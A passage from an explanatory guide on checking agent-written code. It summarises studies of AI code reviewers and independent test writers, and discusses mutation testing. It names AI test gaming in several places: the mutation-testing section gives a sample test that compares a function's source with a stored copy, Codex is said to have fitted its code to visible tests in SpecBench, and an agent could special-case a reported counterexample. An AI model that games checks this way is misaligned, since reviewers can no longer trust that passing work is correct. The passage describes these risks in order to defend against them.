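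In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong, as judged mainly by the stricter tests from *SWE-ABS*. The reviewers could read the repository and run their own tests, but had no internet access and couldn't see the benchmark's tests.

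| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
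| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Suppose 1,000 patches pass their tests and 167 of them are wrong, about the rate for Django in the *SWE-ABS* data. Opus 5.5 at medium effort would reject about 88 of the wrong patches and 48 of the correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 91% would be correct, up from 83% without a reviewer. That improvement is worth ten cents a patch, but about a third of the rejections would be mistaken, and 79 wrong patches would still get through.

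The reviewers may be somewhat better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that checked the labels judged that the issue didn't require the behaviour the stricter test checked for, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. All the reviewers did better on the few patches that clearly broke a stated requirement.

Asking the same reviewer again is unlikely to help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed.

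AI reviewers do worse when they have to find a particular defect in a pull request. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 defects from SWE-bench Verified to the pull requests that had apparently introduced them. Their best reviewers, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, identified about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, identified only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by its comments alone would greatly overestimate its ability to find defects. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found a similar limit with older models, which detected at most 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

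These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Shen and colleagues' reviewers were newer models that could run tests, and they could reject a patch for any reason. The reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* had to name the known defect, and most worked from the list of changes. Human reviewers had presumably missed these defects too, since the projects merged the pull requests. Pereira and colleagues advise using AI reviewers to assist people, not to decide what gets merged. In the working order above, an AI reviewer's comments belong just before the human review. Any comment that claims a bug should include an input that demonstrates it, so that people can check the claim.

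### Whether a reviewer shares the author's mistakes

An AI reviewer may miss a fault for the same reason the author made it. Shen and colleagues found a possible example in reviews by Opus 5.5. When a review relied heavily on the model's memory of the project's real fix from training, Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Opus may check a patch less carefully when it resembles the fix it remembers. But those patches may have been harder to judge, and Opus itself classified which reviews had relied on memory.

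There is little evidence that using a different model for the review helps. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes how AI reviewers comment on agents' work, and says it would take a controlled experiment with planted faults to find out whether agents and reviewers that use different models share fewer blind spots.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with models that write tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. Other sessions then wrote further tests without seeing the first session's conversation or tests. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

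| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|
| the session that wrote the code | 85.1% | none |
| a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session, from the specification alone | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session, from the specification and the code | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session, from the specification first and then the code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
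| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and then the code | 85.1% | 70,000 |

A fresh session of the same model helped, but GPT-5.5, a model from another company, did no better than the original author. This suggests that a team should choose the best available tester before worrying about whether it comes from another company. It doesn't show that using different models is pointless, because GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at this task.

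### Giving the agent a mutation score to reach

An agent that sees surviving mutants can use them to find missing tests, like the bulky-order test that suite C lacked. At Google, tests that developers wrote in response to one mutant usually killed the other mutants in the same line too.

Treating the mutation score as the goal causes trouble because some mutants aren't worth writing a test for. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a Java list created with room for 64 items. Changing the 64 to 16 doesn't affect the program's results, so a test can kill that mutant only by checking how much memory the list reserves. That test would then fail whenever somebody tuned the number.

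An agent told to reach 100% could go further:

```python
def test_source_text():
    source = inspect.getsource(delivery_fee)
    assert source == Path("delivery_fee.txt").read_text()
```

This test compares the text of the function with a stored copy. If the mutation tool writes its mutants to disk, the test kills every one, including those equivalent to the original. It checks nothing about delivery fees, and it fails if anyone renames a variable.

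Less extreme versions are more likely in practice. Becker and colleagues list signs of a brittle test, such as requiring an exact number of calls to a function, a fixed order for items whose order doesn't matter, or access to a program's internals. A reviewer can look for the same signs in tests that an agent wrote to kill mutants. The reviewer can also find brittle tests by refactoring the function without changing its behaviour, since a good test should still pass.

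Petrović and colleagues rely on code authors and reviewers to refuse tests of this kind, and report that these people often do. An agent with a target score has no reason to refuse them. Google doesn't give developers a score at all, partly because they can't work out from a score what to test. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* argues that developers should aim for a better test suite rather than one that kills every mutant.

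A better instruction for an agent would be to go through the surviving mutants one at a time and, for each, either quote the sentence in the request that the mutant violates and add a test, or explain why no test is needed. A person can then check the explanations, which is quicker than looking for brittle tests afterwards.

### Keeping some checks out of the agent's sight

An agent can safely see the static rules, the coverage report and most of the mutants if someone reviews the tests it writes in response. The independent tests should stay hidden so the agent can't fit its code to them, as Codex did in *SpecBench*.

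The agent still needs to know what went wrong. Sion and April propose giving it only a counterexample, with the input, the observed result and the requirement the result violates. For the shop, that would be "an ordinary order of 50 was charged 5, but orders of 50 or more ship free". The agent never sees the test code, and the tester doesn't suggest a fix.

Even if the agent sees only a counterexample, it could add a special case for an order of 50. After each repair, the tester should therefore try other inputs that depend on the same rule. The tester should also limit the number of attempts, as Sion and April did by allowing three.

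### The argument for independent assurance, and its cost

Sion and April argue that tests written by the code's own author should never be enough to release software, even when the author hasn't cheated or misread the request. In their experiment, Sonnet 5.5 did neither, and all 15 programs it built passed the hidden tests. But its own tests didn't check some of that correct behaviour. In one service, it correctly tied a payment's identifier to the user rather than the login session, but never tested this. A later change could have broken that behaviour without causing any of Sonnet's tests to fail.

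They want the tester to be independent in three ways. It should work from the specification without seeing the author's conversation, the author shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop it, and its success shouldn't depend on the code passing. Before any code exists, a person approves the list of things to demonstrate, and at the end decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Working from the specification also reveals unclear requirements. The fresh sessions produced at least one open question about the specification in 91% of runs. Settling such a question before the merge takes less work than finding out later that the agent guessed wrong.

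The measured benefit was modest. Of the 46 planted faults, the two-stage tester detected 11 more often than the author's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. One of the three services showed no gain. Because the author's programs were all correct, the experiment can't show how many real faults independent testing would have stopped.

The main drawback, apart from token use, is false alarms. Only 0.7% of the two-stage tester's tests required behavior that the specification didn't support, but if any failing test had blocked the release, 8 of the 15 correct programs would have been held up. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one bad test (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). The original count of held-up programs was 14 of 15, because the researchers' software couldn't run some of the tests and counted them as failures.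 The agent that had written the code pointed this out in one run.

When an independent test fails, someone should therefore look at the request before the test blocks anything, as in step 6 of the working order. That takes time, so the effort should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A change to who can read customers' documents justifies using an independent tester and reading every disputed result. The first five checks and an ordinary review are probably enough for a change to the layout of a report.
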